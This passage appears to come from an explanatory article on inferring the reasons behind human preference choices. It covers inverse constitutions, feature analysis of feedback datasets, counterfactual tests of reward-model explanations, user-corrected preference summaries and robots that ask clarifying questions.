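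The results for individual people are less impressive than their percentages suggest. With its constitution, the model matched about 11 of the first person's 12 choices, compared with 10 without it. The researchers derived the principles from the same 12 choices, so the score measures how well the principles fit those choices, and a principle that merely described something the choices had in common would have scored just as well. They accept this because they wanted to explain these particular choices and had too few to set some aside for testing.

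When Findeis and colleagues skipped the step that tests each principle and picked principles at random from the grouped proposals, the score on the invented tastes fell from 87% to 52%, about what guessing would give. A language model had written each proposal to explain an actual choice. So a model's first explanation of one choice is often a poor guide to the others, even when it sounds reasonable.

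A principle that passes may still not be anyone's reason for choosing. The researchers say they can't show whether people used the principles, and that quite different constitutions may fit the choices equally well. For the majority choices, three of their six constitutions favoured wordy or redundant answers. The researchers doubt the judges were consciously looking for wordiness. Perhaps the judges wanted more information, and longer answers tended to contain more.

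### Where rival reasons disagree

The descriptions "prefers wordy answers" and "prefers informative answers" predict the same choice whenever the longer answer is also the more informative one. To tell them apart, one needs a pair of answers in which the short one contains everything useful and the long one is mostly padding.

An inferred preference can predict an expert's new choices well and still not be the reason for them. Suppose a circuit designer always picks the circuit with fewer cell types, and that in 90 of 100 new pairs this circuit also has fewer transistors. In the other ten, it has more. "Prefers few transistors" then predicts 90% of her choices, even though it isn't her reason. Another hundred pairs of the same kind would give it about the same score. But it is wrong on all ten pairs where the two reasons disagree. A high average can hide such failures, so an inferred preference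 has to be tested on choices where rival explanations would lead to different predictions.

In our designer example, comparing B with C separates the two reasons, but comparing A with B doesn't. To find a pair that separates them, a program needs at least two candidate reasons. CIPHER writes only one description of each edit, so it has no second reason to compare with the first.

### Features behind thousands of choices

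In *What's in My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) look for the features that drive choices across whole datasets. They convert both answers in a pair into embeddings, long lists of numbers that represent their meaning, and subtract one from the other. A small neural network called a sparse autoencoder represents each difference with about four active features out of 32. A language model reads five pairs in which a feature is strong and describes the feature in words, such as "uses emojis". Another model checks the description against up to 300 other pairs. A regression then estimates how much each feature changes an answer's chance of being chosen, after allowing for the answer's length.

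On average over seven datasets, these features predicted choices with a score of 0.672 (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect). A model trained directly on the choices, without having to give reasons, reached 0.766, so the readable features achieved about two-thirds of that model's improvement over guessing. Movva and colleagues also found over 1.5 times as many statistically significant preferences as an older method, Inverse Constitutional AI. For example, the older method missed that users of LMArena, a website where people compare models, tend to vote against answers that refuse a request.

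For one dataset, the annotators had written down why they made their choices, and the program never saw these explanations. A language model judged whether the explanations matched the program's features. In a sample of 5,000 pairs, 60% of the explanations matched at least one of the features active in that pair, compared with 33% for features picked at random from the inactive ones. This is better than chance, but it doesn't prove that the features were the annotators' reasons, since people's own explanations are unreliable, as Nisbett and Wilson found. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, found that the reasons people gave for their choices reflected how they perceived an answer more than its measurable features. However, people who asked for shorter answers did put less weight on length in their ratings.

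In the same dataset, answers that emphasized sustainability won 34 percentage points less often. Movva and colleagues read the examples and found that sustainability wasn't relevant to the questions. Somebody who wants a recipe may find advice on eco-friendly shopping irritating, whatever she thinks about climate change. Indifference to the environment is a plausible reason for the result, but probably a false one, since three-quarters of these people described themselves as politically centre or left.

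"Dislikes environmentalism" and "dislikes irrelevant material" both fit these data, and both would fit more data of the same kind. They predict different choices on a question such as how to reduce a household's energy use, where the person has asked for an answer about sustainability. Movva and colleagues warn that a model trained on the data could apply the dislike of environmentalism to such questions. They inferred the more likely reason by reading the examples, which is sensible, but only new choices on relevant questions could show which reason is correct.

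The researchers tested one preference on new choices. Most annotators liked bulleted lists, but an estimated 18% preferred paragraphs. Estimating each person's own weight for this feature from up to 16 of her conversations improved predictions of her choices in other conversations by about 1.1%. The gain is small but real, and it concerns individuals, whereas the features for whole datasets describe an average that may not fit anyone.

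### Changing one feature at a time

Researchers can write a pair of answers for which rival reasons predict different preferences, instead of waiting to find one. *RewardExplainer* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) does this for reward models, which are language models trained on human choices to score answers. Given two answers and their scores, a program writes several possible reasons why one scored higher. If a reason is that the winning answer has a numbered list, another model adds a numbered list to the losing answer and removes the list from the winning one, changing as little else as possible. If the reason is right, the losing answer's score should rise and the winning answer's should fall.

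GPT-4o's reasons predicted which answer a reward model preferred 75% to 79% of the time, depending on the reward model, but only 35% to 38% of the reasons passed both checks. A meaningless reason would pass both about a quarter of the time if every rewrite were equally likely to raise or lower the score. So a reason can help predict the preferred answer without identifying why the reward model preferred it. A plausible explanation will usually mention something good about the preferred answer, which helps to identify that answer even if the score depended on something else.

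He and colleagues then used the results of these checks to train smaller models to write reasons that pass both. After training, the smaller models' reasons predicted 82% to 92% of the reward models' preferences, but only 38% to 48% of the reasons passed both checks.

A failed check doesn't prove that a reason was wrong. The numbered list may have helped only because the question asked for steps, in which case adding one elsewhere would do nothing, or the rewrite may have been clumsy. A passed check isn't conclusive either, because adding a list often makes an answer longer, and the added length could explain the change in score. But this method comes closest to testing whether a stated reason influenced a choice, since it involves changing the feature and observing the effect.

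This method works with a reward model because the model can score any number of altered texts without being affected by fatigue or memory of earlier versions. A person may remember the earlier version, and may choose differently the second time for reasons unrelated to the change. Some features are also hard to change separately. Rebuilding circuit B with two types of gate would usually change its transistor count as well, so either difference could explain the designer's new choice.

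### Letting people correct the reasons

*From Weights to Words* (Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas, 2026) describes a test of inferred preferences with about 900 people. Half chose between actions in moral dilemmas and half chose between films. A language model first wrote reasons for choosing each option in many pairs, then condensed them into ten dimensions. For films, these included emotional depth, the amount of action and the intensity of the humour. The researchers then used 20 of each person's choices to estimate how much that person cared about each dimension.

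Wojtowicz and colleagues measured accuracy by predicting each choice from the others. Using the ten dimensions improved accuracy by 8.1 percentage points for dilemmas and 6.8 for films, compared with ten random directions in the embedding space, so the dimensions capture something useful. But for films, the ten directions in which the options varied most predicted choices about as well as the ten dimensions, and those directions have no names or descriptions. The gain in accuracy therefore can't show that "emotional depth" was anyone's reason for choosing a film.

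Some participants also saw the program's inferences after each choice and could correct them. For example, a participant might read that they love emotional depth but aren't into action. One group could keep or remove each inference, and another could change its strength.

| Kind of correction | Change in accuracy, dilemmas | Change in accuracy, films |
|---|---|---|
| Keep or remove | +4.5 points | −0.7 points |
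| Change the strength | +2.3 points | +2.6 points |

These changes are relative to a program that used the same ten dimensions without corrections. The loss in the top row is too small to distinguish from no change. The corrections helped most when the program had seen only a few choices, which is when it had the most competing explanations.

For films, the people who could keep or remove statements clearly preferred the summary of their tastes that used their corrections, even though it didn't predict their choices any better. They may have recognized their own words in it or liked being consulted. A person's agreement with a description of her reasons therefore doesn't confirm it. People can check preferences written in plain language, but this advantage is limited because they may approve a sentence that has no connection with what they do.

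Wojtowicz and colleagues came close to testing cases where rival reasons disagree. Their program searched for pairs of options on which its two versions, with and without the corrections, predicted different choices. Participants rated the corrected version's predictions as more accurate for both dilemmas and films. But each participant rated only one prediction from each version, on different pairs, and saw each prediction before judging it, as ASK's experts did. A stricter test would have participants choose first, on many such pairs, and then count how often each version was right.

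### Asking about what the examples leave open

Researchers in robotics face the same problem when a person shows a robot how to do a task, because many reward functions fit a single demonstration, as in reward inference. *Masked IRL* (2025) narrows them down by combining the demonstration with a spoken or written instruction. For example, a robot that has both may infer that the person moved their arm a certain way to avoid a laptop. The robot uses the instruction to identify which parts of the scene matter and the demonstration to learn what to do about them.

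*GIFT* (2026) has a language model infer the intention behind demonstrations and apply it to new objects. In one task, storing valuables, the training object was a diamond ring, and the program correctly treated laptops and tablets as similar to it. The program therefore distinguished storing valuable things from storing small things, since a ring fits both reasons but a laptop fits only the first. The method also worked with a real robot arm and objects it hadn't seen in training. However, the researchers chose the intention themselves, and it was the one most people would guess. If a person had wanted small things put away, assumptions built into the model about what people usually want might have led it to misread her intention.

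Another approach is to ask the person about features directly. In *Pragmatic Feature Preferences*, a person choosing between mushrooms also says which features mattered. If she mentions colour and shape, the program can infer that weight probably doesn't matter to her, since she would have mentioned it. *Do LLMs Recognize Your Latent Preferences?* (2025) finds that language models can generally uncover hidden preferences by talking to a user, though their success varies greatly with the task. A language model played the user in these tests too, so somebody had already put the preferences into words.

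In *Robots That Know What to Ask* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026), a robot decides what to ask about by comparing several demonstrations of the same task. If the person kept a feature almost constant, such as the distance between a cup and the table's edge, the robot assumes that she cares about that feature and that it has learned her preference. If a feature varied widely, her demonstrations may not have shown what she wants, perhaps because she was concentrating on something else. The robot then explains in words which features it's unsure of and requests demonstrations that address them. This method recovered the intended reward significantly better than requesting demonstrations at random.

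If transistor counts varied from module to module, the method could be used to ask a circuit designer about them. But a feature can also stay constant because a person never considered an alternative. If a designer used uniform cells only because she had never heard of circuit C's gate, the program would treat them as her preference and ask her about something else.
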